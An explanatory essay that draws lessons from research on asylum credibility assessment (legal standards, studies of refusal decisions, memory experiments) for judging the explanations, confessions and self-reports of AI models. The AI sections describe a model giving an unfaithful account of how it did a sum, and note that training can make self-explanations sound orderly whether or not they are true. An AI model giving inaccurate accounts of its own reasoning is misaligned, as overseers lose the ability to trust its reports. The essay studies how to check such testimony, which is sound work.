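# What the failures of asylum credibility assessment teach about judging AI testimony

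## How is a claim judged when nothing outside it can confirm it?

Credibility assessment is the part of an asylum decision in which the adjudicator (an official, tribunal member or judge) decides which of the applicant's statements to accept as true. Applicants, who are asking a state to protect them as refugees, usually describe events in another country, often without documents or available witnesses to confirm them. The adjudicator therefore looks closely at whether the account contradicts itself, how much detail it contains and how likely the events seem. Adjudicators treat these features, called cues, as signs of truth or deceit. Psychologists and lawyers have studied these cues since the early 2000s and have found that several mislead.

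People who oversee AI systems have a related problem. A language model's output can include an explanation of its behavior, an admission that it broke a rule, or a statement of how confident it is in an answer. An overseer (a person, or sometimes another AI system, that judges such statements) has to decide whether to believe them, and tends to check, as asylum officers do, whether the account is consistent, specific and plausible. Asylum offices have relied on these criteria for decades, and researchers have tested some of them. It is less clear how far the findings apply to language models, because a model is very different from a human speaker.

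### The asylum decision

The 1951 Refugee Convention, the treaty on which most asylum law rests, defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who cannot, or out of fear will not, turn to that country for protection. The person must have a "well-founded" fear of being persecuted on one of five grounds: "race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion". A person does not qualify just by fleeing a famine. Herlihy and Turner (2015) remark in *Untested assumptions* that it is odd for a legal definition to centre on an emotion.

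States that signed the treaty design their own procedures, with non-binding guidance from a handbook published by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. Under the handbook, the applicant first supplies the facts, and the examiner then assesses the evidence and the credibility of the applicant's statements. Britain divides the work the same way, but the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), which British caseworkers must follow, also requires caseworkers to help applicants, because they may not know which facts matter.

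In Britain an asylum applicant has a screening interview and later a substantive one. According to the companion guidance *Asylum interviews*, the substantive interview is meant to establish "as far as possible" whether the person meets the requirements. The applicant and caseworker often speak through an interpreter. The caseworker compares the answers with the screening record, any written statement and whatever relatives have said, and should put discrepancies to the applicant, who may be able to explain them. If the Home Office refuses the claim and the applicant appeals, a judge goes over the same account again. A person may therefore tell the story three or four times, to different listeners, over months or years.

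There are doubts about how well officials conduct these interviews. In March 2026 UNHCR published an audit of British asylum interviews and made ten recommendations. The Home Office accepted seven in full and three in part, according to EIN (2026), an information service on immigration law. The accepted measures include better training in questioning and credibility assessment.

Documents seldom settle an asylum claim. States that torture people generally don't publicise it, as Herlihy and Turner point out, and few people flee with documents that prove their case. The Home Office tells its staff that documents may also be missing because the person left in a hurry, cannot safely contact relatives at home, or received threats that nobody wrote down. Sexual orientation and religious belief are especially hard to document. British caseworkers may therefore accept a claim of torture without a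 medical report, or a claim of political activity without independent proof, if the account meets the standards described below.

A British caseworker decides an asylum claim in two stages. Suppose an invented applicant says that he organised for an opposition party, that the police held him twice, and that they tortured him the second time. The caseworker first identifies the "material facts", the ones on which the claim depends, and decides whether each is more likely than not to be true, looking at the evidence as a whole. The caseworker then considers whether, given the accepted facts, there is a reasonable likelihood that the man would be persecuted if he went back, whether the state there would protect him, and whether he could live safely in another part of the country. If the caseworker believes the party work and the first arrest but not the torture, the second stage assesses the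 risk to a minor activist with one arrest. He may well lose, even though the caseworker believed most of what he said.

Disbelieving one fact can also lead an assessor to doubt others. The Home Office warns its staff that rejecting one fact does not automatically mean rejecting the rest, but it lets them doubt facts that depend on the rejected one. For example, if a man's account of his politics seems too vague to be true, staff may also doubt the detention he says his politics led to. A lie can have the same effect. In *MA (Somalia)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court warned against dismissing an appeal merely because the applicant had lied. It held that some lies matter little, but that a lie on a central issue may matter a great deal.

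### Five indicators, and three legal systems

In 2013 UNHCR published *Beyond Proof*, a study of how European states assess credibility, which drew in part on reviews of memory research. It contains a list of five indicators:

- sufficient detail, of a kind specific to the applicant's own experience;
- internal consistency, meaning agreement among the applicant's own statements, spoken and written;
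- consistency with what relatives and other witnesses say;
- consistency with outside information, chiefly country-of-origin information (reports on conditions in the applicant's country);
- plausibility, or how likely the events seem to the person judging them.

When other evidence is missing, assessors are left with detail, internal consistency and plausibility, which they can judge from the account alone. Country information is of limited help because it may confirm that police in a certain city beat demonstrators in June without showing whether they beat this applicant.

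British guidance follows the list almost item by item, but it treats no indicator as a necessary condition and requires caseworkers to allow for personal circumstances such as age, schooling, trauma, shame and culture. The Home Office gives the example of a 16-year-old whose claim rests on his father's activism. The boy can give only a little detail about what his father did, but his account is consistent and fits reports that many adults in the area support his father's party. The caseworker should attribute the lack of detail to the boy's age and can accept the father's activism as fact.

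The same guidance distinguishes significant contradictions from minor ones. If an applicant says he supported the opposition and a witness says he was on the government's side, that is significant. If he says he left home at nine and his wife says half past nine, the caseworker can usually disregard the difference. Interpreters also introduce contradictions, for instance by translating the same word for "commander" as "sergeant" in one interview and "captain" in the next. The Home Office also says caseworkers must not judge credibility by whether an applicant weeps, trembles or stays calm.

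These rules cover claims made on or after 28 June 2022, when the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 raised the standard for past facts to "more likely than not". The index page of UK Visas and Immigration (2012), last updated in September 2023, lists a separate version for earlier claims.

American law differs sharply on demeanour and on small contradictions. Since the REAL ID Act of 2005, a judge may base a credibility finding on the applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness" (quoted in a ruling on FindLaw), on the inherent plausibility of the account, and on whether the applicant's statements are consistent with one another and with other evidence. Before the Act, some courts applied a "heart of the matter" rule, under which a judge could not disbelieve an applicant over inconsistencies that were not central to the claim. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that the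 Act replaced this rule for applications filed on or after 11 May 2005, so a judge can now consider any inconsistency that bears on the applicant's truthfulness.

A judge still needs more than trivial inconsistencies with no bearing on truthfulness to find an applicant not credible, according to another appeal ruling on FindLaw. But one discrepancy can be the whole basis of a refusal. In an appeal to the Second Circuit, an applicant named Singh challenged a finding that he argued rested solely on a difference between his border interview and his hearing testimony. He conceded the difference but objected that the agency had never assessed how reliable the border interview was, a check the court had required before 2005.

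The European Union's Qualification Regulation (Regulation 2024/1347) replaces a 2011 directive and applies from 1 July 2026. It is one of ten laws in the Pact on Migration and Asylum, which as a whole entered into application on 12 June, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA 2026). Under the regulation, if an applicant has no documents to support a statement, the adjudicator may not demand further evidence when certain conditions are met, a principle known as the benefit of the doubt. One condition is that the applicant's statements are coherent and plausible and do not run counter to available information. Detail and demeanour are not among the conditions.

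A half-hour discrepancy between a husband's and wife's accounts might count against a claim in New York but normally wouldn't in Croydon. None of the three systems specifies in law how much a contradiction or a vague answer should change the adjudicator's opinion.

### How much a cue is worth

A cue is useful to the extent that it turns up more often in false accounts than in true ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

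likelihood ratio = (share of false accounts that show the cue) ÷ (share of true accounts that show the cue)

If the ratio is 1, the cue is equally common in true and false claims, and the judge learns nothing from it. A ratio above 1 points towards falsehood, and one below 1 points towards truth.

Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 60 are truthful and 40 are not. Contradictions appear in the accounts of 30 of the truthful and 32 of the untruthful. (The figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.)

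| | Truthful | Untruthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account contains a contradiction | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Account contains none | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Self-contradiction appears in 80% of false accounts and 50% of true ones, so it is 1.6 times as common in false accounts. Of the 62 people who contradicted themselves, 30 were telling the truth. An adjudicator who knew only the 80% figure might therefore overestimate how strongly a contradiction indicates lying.

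The ratio also shows how far an adjudicator's opinion should move. Before the adjudicator hears anything, the odds that an applicant is lying are 40 to 60. A contradiction multiplies those odds by 1.6, making them 32 to 30, which raises the chance of lying from 40% to just under 52%. A consistent account has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the chance from 40% to 21% (8 of the 38 applicants who give consistent accounts). In this example, then, consistency is better evidence of truth than contradiction is of lying.

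Suppose the office disbelieves everyone who contradicts themselves. It makes 38 mistakes, rejecting 30 truthful people and believing 8 untruthful ones. If it believed everybody, it would make 40. The rule leads to two fewer mistakes per hundred people, but most of the mistakes are now rejections of people who told the truth. A person who contradicts themselves has a 48% chance of being truthful, which is just short of "more likely than not", so a British caseworker with no other evidence would have to reject all 62. Under the lower standard that applies to older British claims, 48% would be more than enough.

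The chance that a contradictory applicant is untruthful also depends on how many people in the group are untruthful. If 80 of the 100 were truthful and the ratio stayed the same, 56 people would contradict themselves and 40 of those, or 71%, would be telling the truth. Cues can also overlap. Suppose vagueness also has a ratio of 1.6. If vagueness and contradiction arose independently, among the truthful and among the untruthful alike, an adjudicator could multiply the two ratios to get 2.56, and a vague and contradictory applicant in the original group would have a 63% chance of being untruthful. But a poor memory produces both. In the extreme case, where exactly the same people are vague and contradictory, the second cue adds nothing and the figure stays at 52%. A refusal letter that counts every lapse separately can therefore make a weak case for refusal look strong.

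An asylum office can rarely fill in such a table for its own applicants because it rarely has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether an account was true.

### Three kinds of AI testimony

AI testimony is what a model says about its own actions, reasons or states when an overseer has to decide whether to believe it. A model's answer to a chemistry question is not testimony in this sense, because anyone can look it up.

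An explanation gives the model's reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, then asked how it had reached 95. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. When the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that one pathway had instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The answer was correct and the explanation sounded right, but the explanation was not faithful, meaning that it did not name the factors that actually produced the answer. Overseers also treat the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, as an explanation.

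A confession is a model's report that it broke a rule, took a shortcut or failed. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a report after its main answer, stating where it had and had not followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting to a shortcut did not lower the model's reward for the answer.

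A self-report describes an internal state, such as how confident the model is or what it is currently representing. In another Anthropic experiment, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a chosen concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model sometimes named the concept, but more often did not. The design is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer.

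A model's statement is more like an asylum claim when an overseer has less to compare it with. An overseer can easily check a model's confession that it deleted a file if there is a record of the deletion. But a record of actions does not show why the model acted or what state it was in, so on those questions the overseer is closer to the position of an adjudicator who has a statement and no documents.

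### How a model differs from an applicant

An applicant has one memory, and each telling can affect the next. Herlihy and Turner describe a woman who, in an early research interview, placed a sexual assault "in the early hours of Tuesday morning", repeating the wording of the police record. Left to her own reflections, she later thought of it as happening on a Monday night. An overseer can avoid this contamination by rerunning the model a thousand times from the same starting point, with no trace of its earlier answers. The overseer can also change one thing between runs, which an adjudicator cannot do with the events in an applicant's past. If a model denies that a hint in the question influenced its answer, and the answer reliably changes when the overseer removes the hint, the denial was wrong.

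Being able to copy a model is a more doubtful advantage. An overseer can question several copies separately, as police question suspects in separate rooms. But the problem of overlapping cues recurs here in a severe form, because the copies have the same training and tend to make the same errors. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

A model that works as an agent, editing files or sending messages, can leave a log of every command. Unlike country-of-origin information, which describes a place, a log can record the act that the testimony is about. An overseer who has one can test many confessions directly and look for faults that the model failed to confess. This works only if developers have recorded the relevant events and a person or program reads the record.

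Researchers can also inspect the network itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum. Asylum law has nothing comparable. A medical report may show that scars are consistent with torture, but it cannot show what an applicant remembers. Researchers can so far trace only some of the computation behind a model's answer. Inspection also requires access to the network, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks, although it can rerun the model as often as it likes.

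Together, these powers let an overseer train or instruct models to misbehave in known ways, question them, and count how often each cue appears in true and false accounts. The asylum office could not make such a count for its 100 applicants. The counts give a measured likelihood ratio for each cue, but the ratio holds only for models and situations like those tested.

The last difference, which works against the overseer, is that a developer trains the model it later questions, whereas a state does not bring up the people who ask it for asylum. That training shapes how the model talks about itself. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer orderly, specific and reasonable explanations, training on their ratings will tend to produce such explanations whether or not they are true, and the likelihood ratios of those cues will drift towards 1. Applicants also get help with their accounts.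 Herlihy and Turner accept that some people set out to deceive, and that legal representatives, earlier applicants or the internet may aid them. But adjudicators do not normally coach the applicants they judge, while a model's developer is often both coach and judge. An outside overseer, such as a regulator or a customer, may not know what the training rewarded.

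## What do officials rely on when they disbelieve an applicant?

Officials and judges who refuse an asylum claim usually have to explain why in writing. Research teams in Britain, Australia, Finland and Canada have studied these decisions to find the reasons given for disbelieving applicants. Canadian adjudicators cited an inconsistency in almost nine out of ten decisions where they found that the applicant had lied. Finnish officials objected more often to missing detail and unlikely events than to inconsistency, and they mentioned consistency more often when they believed a statement than when they rejected one.

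### Inferences and assumptions

Suppose an applicant tells one official that the police held her for three weeks and another that they held her for four. An adjudicator notices the difference and concludes that she invented the detention. In *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections*, Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2025) call the step from observation to conclusion an inference. The inference depends on an assumption, which the adjudicator accepts without proof. Here, the assumption is that truthful people give the same account each time.

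The assumption is much easier to test than the inference. Nobody can find out how long this woman was in a cell, but a psychologist can interview people who have no reason to lie and count how often their accounts change. The assumption is in effect a guess that people are much more likely to contradict themselves when they are lying than when they are telling the truth. An overseer who distrusts a model because it explained the same action in two ways makes a similar guess about models.

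### How the teams read the decisions

Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner (2010), in *What Assumptions about Human Behaviour Underlie Asylum Judgments?*, developed the method on British appeal rulings from 2001 to 2007, which two law firms supplied with their clients' consent. Herlihy read 20 rulings and marked every phrase in which the judge seemed to assume something about how people behave. She used these phrases to draft a definition of an assumption and a set of categories, and Gleeson coded the same rulings without seeing her marks. The two then coded ten new rulings, stopping when they no longer found new kinds of assumption. The team sorted only the 117 assumptions from those ten rulings into themes.

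Later papers give different sizes for this sample. The Finnish study reports 30 rulings and the Canadian one 20, although Herlihy co-wrote the Canadian paper. *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner, 2023) describes both stages, with 20 rulings used for the definition and ten more for the analysis.

The British themes were how people behave in the country they fled, how they behave in the asylum system, and what a truthful account is like. *Filling Gaps and Verifying Facts* (Dowd, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) applied the same three themes to 50 randomly selected cases that Australia's Refugee Review Tribunal decided in 2015.

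Jenny Skrifvars and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations*, studied first decisions, whereas the British and Australian teams had studied appeals. From 200 random files from 2017 and 2018, they dropped 46 that had expired or that the immigration service had not investigated, and 98 in which the official made no explicit comment on credibility. Of the 56 left, 47 were refusals, largely because Finnish officials do not have to explain why they believed someone. The coders counted a remark only if the official drew a conclusion from it, so they excluded "You have reported things inconsistently" but included a statement that the service did not believe a kidnapping story because it lacked detail.

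Evans Cameron and colleagues asked Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board for a random sample of 350 refusals from 2019 and had received 150 when the work began. They used 30 to check that their coders agreed with one another and analysed the other 120, which were written by 78 adjudicators. Three law students identified the inferences, and three psychology graduate students coded the assumptions. Three refugee lawyers rated how much legal support each kind of inference gave to the finding that the applicant was lying.

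The teams used "assumption" in different senses. The British team counted any explanation a judge gave of someone's behaviour, intentions or motives. The Australian team defined assumptions as conclusions "not solidly grounded in evidence" (quoted by Evans Cameron and colleagues), so every assumption it identified was weak by definition. The Finnish team counted something closer to what the Canadian team calls an inference.

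The Finnish and Canadian figures also measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Finland's are shares of all the assumptions in the sample, while Canada's are shares of decisions in which a given reason appears at least once. A reason can appear in most decisions and still make up a small part of what officials write. The British and Australian teams described kinds of assumption but did not measure how often officials relied on each.

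### What Canadian adjudicators cited

Canadian adjudicators found that the applicant had lied in 73% of the 120 refusals, including cases in which they generally believed the applicant but thought he or she had lied about a particular point. The paper counts 87 of these decisions in one place and 89 everywhere else, including its tables. The difference is small (89 would be 74%), and the figures below use 89. In an earlier set of 303 Canadian refusals, adjudicators found that the applicant had lied in 85%, and 72% of all 303 rested on credibility alone.

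The adjudicators cited inconsistency in 78 of the 89 decisions. In 67 decisions the applicant's own statements conflicted. In 49 they conflicted with another source, such as a relative's testimony or a police report. (Many decisions included both.)

The lawyers rated each inference by judging how much easier it would be to persuade the Federal Court to overturn the refusal if the adjudicator had left that inference out. They judged that inconsistency alone was arguably enough to uphold the deception finding in 32 of the 78 decisions that cited it, or 41%. The next highest figure was 18%, for an implausible response to danger. These ratings concern what would survive in court, so they don't show how strongly a contradiction points to lying.

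| Type | What the adjudicator relied on | Decisions (of 89) | Enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Inconsistency | 78 (88%) | 32 of 78 |
| Inference | Supporting evidence that proves little | 60 (67%) | 4 of 60 |
| Inference | Story otherwise illogical or unlikely | 35 (39%) | 3 of 34 |
| Inference | Implausible response to danger | 34 (38%) | 6 of 34 |
| Inference | Lack of supporting evidence | 34 (38%) | 2 of 34 |
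| Assumption | Truthful people do not contradict themselves | 63 (71%) | not rated |
| Assumption | People can explain their own memory, motives and behaviour | 60 (67%) | not rated |
| Assumption | People know what matters for an asylum claim | 53 (60%) | not rated |
| Assumption | Someone who lies about one thing lies about others | 43 (48%) | not rated |
| Assumption | Truthful accounts are detailed and specific | 42 (47%) | not rated |

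(The lawyers' ratings omit one of the 35 "illogical or unlikely" decisions because of a coding error.)

The second row probably overstates how often weak documents lead to disbelief. In some of the 60 decisions, the adjudicator thought a document was forged or suspicious. More often, the adjudicator had already concluded that the applicant was lying and then gave little weight to a document such as a letter from the applicant's mother, on the grounds that she was only repeating what she had been told. Canadian adjudicators usually have to explain why supporting evidence does not remove their doubts, so much of this row may record a result of disbelief rather than a cause. The coders noticed the difference but could not reliably tell the two apart.

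Adjudicators also doubted applicants who they thought had not done enough to escape danger. They cited a failure to claim asylum in another country in 18 decisions, a return home in 16, and a delay in leaving in 12. These objections nearly always rested on the assumption that frightened people act rationally and consistently, which the coders found in 29 of the 34 decisions.

The earlier studies had not singled out the assumption that people can explain their own memory, motives and behaviour. Evans Cameron and colleagues think it is common partly because of fair-hearing rules. Canadian adjudicators must let applicants respond to serious doubts, so they ask why the applicant said three weeks at the interview and four at the hearing, or why she waited so long to claim asylum. She may reply that she was confused, or that she needed time to work out what to do. Whether the adjudicator believes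 her depends partly on how well he or she thinks a truthful person understands her own mind. The coders found this assumption in 51 of the 78 decisions that cited inconsistency, though not necessarily in the reasoning about the inconsistency.

Adjudicators named a lack of detail as a sign of lying in only 14 decisions, but the psychology students found the assumption that truthful accounts are detailed in 42. One possible reason for the difference is that adjudicators may call an event's omission from a written statement an inconsistency, although this objection also assumes that a truthful person would have included the event.

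### Finland, and judges who disagreed

Skrifvars and colleagues found 449 assumptions in the 56 Finnish decisions, between 1 and 22 in each. Of these, 72.4% led the official to disbelieve the applicant or take a negative view of the account. Almost a third of all the assumptions were about consistency, almost a quarter about detail and more than a third about plausibility.

These shares combine favourable and unfavourable assumptions. Consistency accounted for 77.4% of the favourable ones, and plausibility for none. The published percentages imply that about 96 of the roughly 124 favourable assumptions concerned consistency, and that fewer than 150 assumptions concerned consistency in total. Finnish officials therefore used consistency to support belief about twice as often as they used inconsistency to support disbelief, even though they refused most of the claims. Around half of the unfavourable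 assumptions concerned plausibility.

However, the plausibility figure includes a large group of cases that may not belong in it. About a quarter of all 449 assumptions were findings that a threat was not personal, for example because it came from general insecurity in the country or concerned a relative. An official can believe such an account and still decide that it does not meet the legal test, and the researchers often could not tell whether the official had disbelieved the applicant or made this legal judgment. Without this group, plausibility falls to roughly a tenth of the total. In one of the remaining cases, an official did not believe that a woman had heard her rapist's name, because she said she had been partly unconscious. In another, an official doubted that a law firm had written a document with several typing errors.

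The British judges often disagreed about what was plausible. One thought it implausible that a family had kept its car packed with important documents, ready to flee. Another said that part of an account stretched the imagination but that this was no reason to disbelieve it. Herlihy and colleagues found that the judges also differed on how far one falsehood should count against the rest of a story. One judge held a man's probable sale of false passports against his claim that he was at risk because of his sexuality. Another wrote that disbelieving one part of an appellant's evidence would not make the rest false.

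An Australian tribunal member rejected a claim that an applicant's husband and children had been threatened, reasoning that a threatened family would have moved house. According to Skrifvars and colleagues, the Australian team found that tribunal members also approached credibility inconsistently, and that many of their assumptions about demeanour, consistency and detail contradicted accepted psychology. British and Australian judges sometimes relied on doubtful assumptions to believe people as well as to disbelieve them.

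### What the written reasons leave out

The Canadian sample consists entirely of refusals, and the Finnish one is 84% refusals. The Australian cases were selected at random, but most were probably refusals too. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which absorbed the Refugee Review Tribunal in 2015, granted a visa in 12% of its protection decisions between then and May 2022, according to the Kaldor Centre's *Breaking down the data*. Only the British team deliberately collected both successful and failed appeals. One judge in that sample was impressed that a man had got through more than an hour of cross-examination without serious discrepancies.

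The studies include too few accepted claims to show how much a cue influenced the outcome. Canadian adjudicators cited inconsistency in 88% of their deception findings, but the applicants they believed may have contradicted themselves too. If those applicants did so nearly as often, something else must have led adjudicators to disbelieve the others, and the contradictions mainly served to justify the refusals.

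The counts also depend on the coders' judgement. In the Finnish study, two coders identified 109 assumptions between them, 88 of which both had marked. About half of their disagreements were over whether a passage contained one assumption or two. In the Canadian study, agreement ranged from "moderate" to "almost perfect" for nearly all categories but was only "fair" for four, including assumptions about how persecutors and other third parties behave. Lawyers who had spent three to five years representing refugee claimants rated the legal support, and government lawyers might have rated the same decisions differently. Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2024) published the coded decisions and codebooks in a dataset with the same title as their paper, so other researchers can repeat the work.

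An adjudicator's written reasons may not be the real ones. Canadian adjudicators must give reasonable grounds for a refusal, and Evans Cameron and colleagues accept that some may cite an inconsistency because it conveniently supports a conclusion they reached in another way. A decision letter, like a language model's account of how it did a sum, can be sensible without being faithful to how the result was reached. The Finnish letters contained no assumptions about demeanour. The officials may have ignored demeanour, as UNHCR advises, or they may have been influenced by it and left it out.

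Some experimental evidence suggests that people do leave demeanour out of their stated reasons. In *The Effect of an 'Appearance, Presentation and Demeanour' Instruction* (2025), Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Friesen had 275 lay people judge a simulated refugee hearing. An instruction not to rely on the applicant's demeanour had no significant effect on whether participants believed the applicant, but those who received it cited demeanour significantly less often in their reasons. Experienced adjudicators might respond differently, but if they also leave demeanour out, a coder who reads only the finished decision could not tell.

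The coders also could not tell which applicants had been lying. Dowd and colleagues did not have the hearing records, which are not public, so they could not compare a tribunal member's reasoning with everything the applicant had said. An adjudicator can disbelieve a liar for a bad reason, and a truthful applicant can contradict herself on an important point. The coding studies measure only how often officials mention contradictions, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from them. Some of the 78 Canadian decisions that cited inconsistency may well have concerned people who were lying, but we cannot tell from the decisions how many.

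## Does a contradiction show that the speaker is lying?

If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the speaker may not know it. Truthful people often contradict themselves, sometimes about things that seem hard to forget. *Just Tell Us What Happened To You*, a review of memory research (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012), quotes two British refusal letters that relied on small discrepancies. One applicant had written of hiding at a friend's house for four days and later said three. Another said they had stayed with a friend until 30 October 1995, when their parents rang with news that a court had sentenced the Nigerian activist Ken Saro-Wiwa, but the court sentenced him on 31 October. In both letters the Home Office said such differences cast doubt on the claim.

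Language models contradict themselves too. They don't forget as people do, but most known causes of their contradictions don't involve lying either.

### Why truthful accounts change

Psychologists have found that people rebuild an event each time they recall it, partly from what they kept of the event and partly from general knowledge of how such events go. Many people instead think of memory as a recording that a witness can play back. Evans Cameron, then a refugee lawyer in Toronto, reviewed decades of this research in *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory* (2010), which describes the experiments in the rest of this subsection.

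Dates are especially unreliable because people rarely remember when something happened and usually work it out from clues. Researchers interviewed thirteen witnesses who had seen a man shot dead four to five months earlier, and ten of them got the month wrong. A concentration camp survivor remembered that it was not quite winter when he arrived and reasoned that it must have been November or December, but the camp's records showed that he arrived in July. When survey researchers compared crime victims' answers with police files, 20% of the dates were wrong.

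People are not much better at saying how often something happened, how long it lasted or what came first. Their estimates of how many cheques they wrote in the past week are typically off by about half. In one experiment, people photographed their day and that evening put just over half of the pictures in the right order. Two months later they managed 36%. Canada's refugee board once disbelieved a man partly because he could not say how long he had taken to dig his own grave at gunpoint. The Federal Court overturned the decision. Estimates like these easily contradict each other. A woman who never counted the threatening phone calls she received may guess three when asked in March and four when asked in September.

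Similar events also blend together. Someone who parks in a different place every day cannot say where the car was two weeks ago, and the same happens with terrible events. Four children abused for months by a prostitution and pornography ring gave the police detailed statements, and several hundred seized tapes and photographs confirmed that the statements were broadly accurate. Yet the children had no memory of 39% of the documented acts and insisted that some of those acts had never happened. If the police arrested a man five times and an adjudicator asks about "the arrest", he may describe the second one at his interview and the fourth at his appeal.

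People add new material when they retell a memory. When people described a childhood memory and then described it again two months later, roughly 40% to 60% of the second account was new, possibly because the first attempt starts a search of memory that continues afterwards. Some of the new material may also come from other people. A Polish researcher showed thirty school-leavers a video in which an actor, posing as a fellow student, described their final exam and graduation ball and added invented details. Twenty-nine later included some of those details in their own memories. Asylum applicants may pick up details in the same way, since they often live in shelters with people who have been through similar things.

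All this can produce contradictions as well as gaps and additions. In several studies, about 20% of what witnesses said the second time conflicted with what they had said the first time, although other studies found few conflicts. One witness to a shooting told the police that a woman at the scene had rotting teeth and faded jeans, but months later recalled very white teeth and new jeans.

### Refugees with no reason to lie

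Most of these experiments used students or crime witnesses. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested refugees in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (*BMJ*, 2002). They recruited 27 Kosovan Albanians and 16 Bosnians in England, whom Britain had admitted as groups under a United Nations programme. None had needed to tell a story to get protection, and the interviews had no bearing on any legal case or treatment. Four Bosnians dropped out after the first interview, leaving 39 people.

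Herlihy interviewed everyone twice through an interpreter, 3 to 32 weeks apart. Each person described one traumatic event and one ordinary event and answered the same fifteen questions about each, such as when it happened. After every answer, the participant said whether that detail was central or peripheral to the experience. Questionnaires measured depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

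The researchers counted the details that differed in the second interview, including new ones, and divided by the number of details in the first. The average was 0.32, and individual scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.65, so nobody gave exactly the same account twice. Because additions counted as differences, the average is not the share of details that people contradicted. One man first said of the military police that "we were slapped around" and later that "we were badly beaten". The researchers suggest that he may simply have been in a different mood, though an adjudicator might call the change exaggeration.

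Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Among people with many PTSD symptoms, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70). People with fewer symptoms showed no such pattern (−0.12). If this result holds, an asylum office that takes longer to decide will find more discrepancies in the accounts of its most traumatised applicants, and may refuse them because of those discrepancies.

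But that result is weaker than the others. The researchers had not predicted it and accept that it may be due to chance. The Bosnians waited an average of 159 days between interviews and the Kosovans 29, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from other differences between the groups. Among the Kosovans alone, the finding on peripheral details was borderline and did not hold up in a statistical test that makes fewer assumptions about the data. According to the 2012 review, a later team did not reproduce the findings, but its study had only seven participants.

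The study included no liars, so it gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true accounts that show the cue. That share was 100%. If every true account contains a discrepancy, the likelihood ratio for containing one cannot exceed 1, even if every false account contains one too. An adjudicator could still learn something from the number of discrepancies or from what they concern.

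### Is memory for trauma different?

Adjudicators sometimes assume that nobody could forget the details of a terrible event. One British immigration judge wrote, "I would have expected a raped person to know when they were raped". Researchers disagree about whether traumatic memories are unusually stable, and the 2012 review by Herlihy and colleagues describes evidence on both sides.

Peace and Porter questioned 49 volunteers about a traumatic event and a positive one, then again after three months and after about four years. The traumatic memories were more consistent. Another team found that adults with documented histories of childhood sexual abuse still recalled it accurately 12 to 21 years after the abuse came to light. But both groups may have included many people who had talked through their experiences with someone supportive, which tends to make a memory more orderly. Many asylum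 applicants have not had that chance.

War veterans and refugees have given much less stable answers. Southwick and colleagues gave 59 American veterans of the Gulf War a checklist of 19 experiences one month after they came home and again at two years. According to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, 52 of them changed at least one answer. Over a third changed their answer to "extreme threat to your personal safety", the item changed most often, with as many going from yes to no as from no to yes. In another study, 376 Bosnian refugees answered a similar checklist in 1996 and 1999, and all but four changed something. In 1996, 115 of them said they had witnessed rape, but in 1999 none did. It is hard to believe that 115 people forgot, and the researchers point to the wish to leave such things in the past and the difficulty of talking about rape at all.

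The two sets of findings may concern different kinds of memory. People with PTSD have involuntary flashes of an event as well as a story they can tell deliberately, and the studies have not separated the two. According to the review, researchers have tended to take sides instead of asking when trauma memories stay stable and when they do not. An adjudicator does not need to wait for an answer, though, because neither set of findings supports a rule that a truthful survivor's account never changes.

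### Different questions, different records

An adjudicator who finds a contradiction is usually comparing two documents, both shaped by the questions asked as well as by the applicant's memory. In Canada, applicants first fill in a form that asks for all the significant events, and an adjudicator later questions them in person about particular points. Evans Cameron argues that it would be hard to design a procedure that produced more inconsistencies. People answering an open question leave out things they would remember if asked about them specifically. In one survey, people who had been in hospital within the past ten weeks failed to mention it only 3% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had been there a year earlier. They are unlikely to have forgotten being in hospital, but the general question did not bring it to mind.

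Applicants also leave things out on purpose, for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a British charity, asked professionals who work with asylum seekers why accounts differ. They said that an interviewer may have asked a direct question on one occasion and not on another, and that people who had taken part in violence or betrayal often kept quiet about it at first out of shame, guilt or mistrust. Others feared traffickers or the authorities of their home country, whom they sometimes suspected of working with British officials.

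Interpreters can introduce contradictions. In a Canadian case from 2009, an interpreter mistranslated several questions, rendered some answers inaccurately and added words that the applicant, Sherpa, had not said. The interpreter also used English words 270 times while interpreting, and she acknowledged that Sherpa had trouble understanding her because they came from different places and had different accents. The Federal Court nevertheless found her interpretation precise enough on the points that mattered.

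It may not even be clear whether two statements conflict. When researchers in one experiment asked 78 assistants whether a suspect's successive statements were consistent, half said yes and half said no.

### Do liars contradict themselves more often?

Experiments by the Swedish psychologists Granhag and Strömwall suggest that liars contradict themselves no more than truthful people do. The psychologists and their colleagues had some volunteers lie and others tell the truth in repeated interviews, and found the two kinds of account "equally consistent over time", as Evans Cameron reports. Their explanation is that a liar tries to remember what he said last time, while a truthful person tries to remember what happened. Reconstructing the event each time introduces errors that repeating a script avoids.

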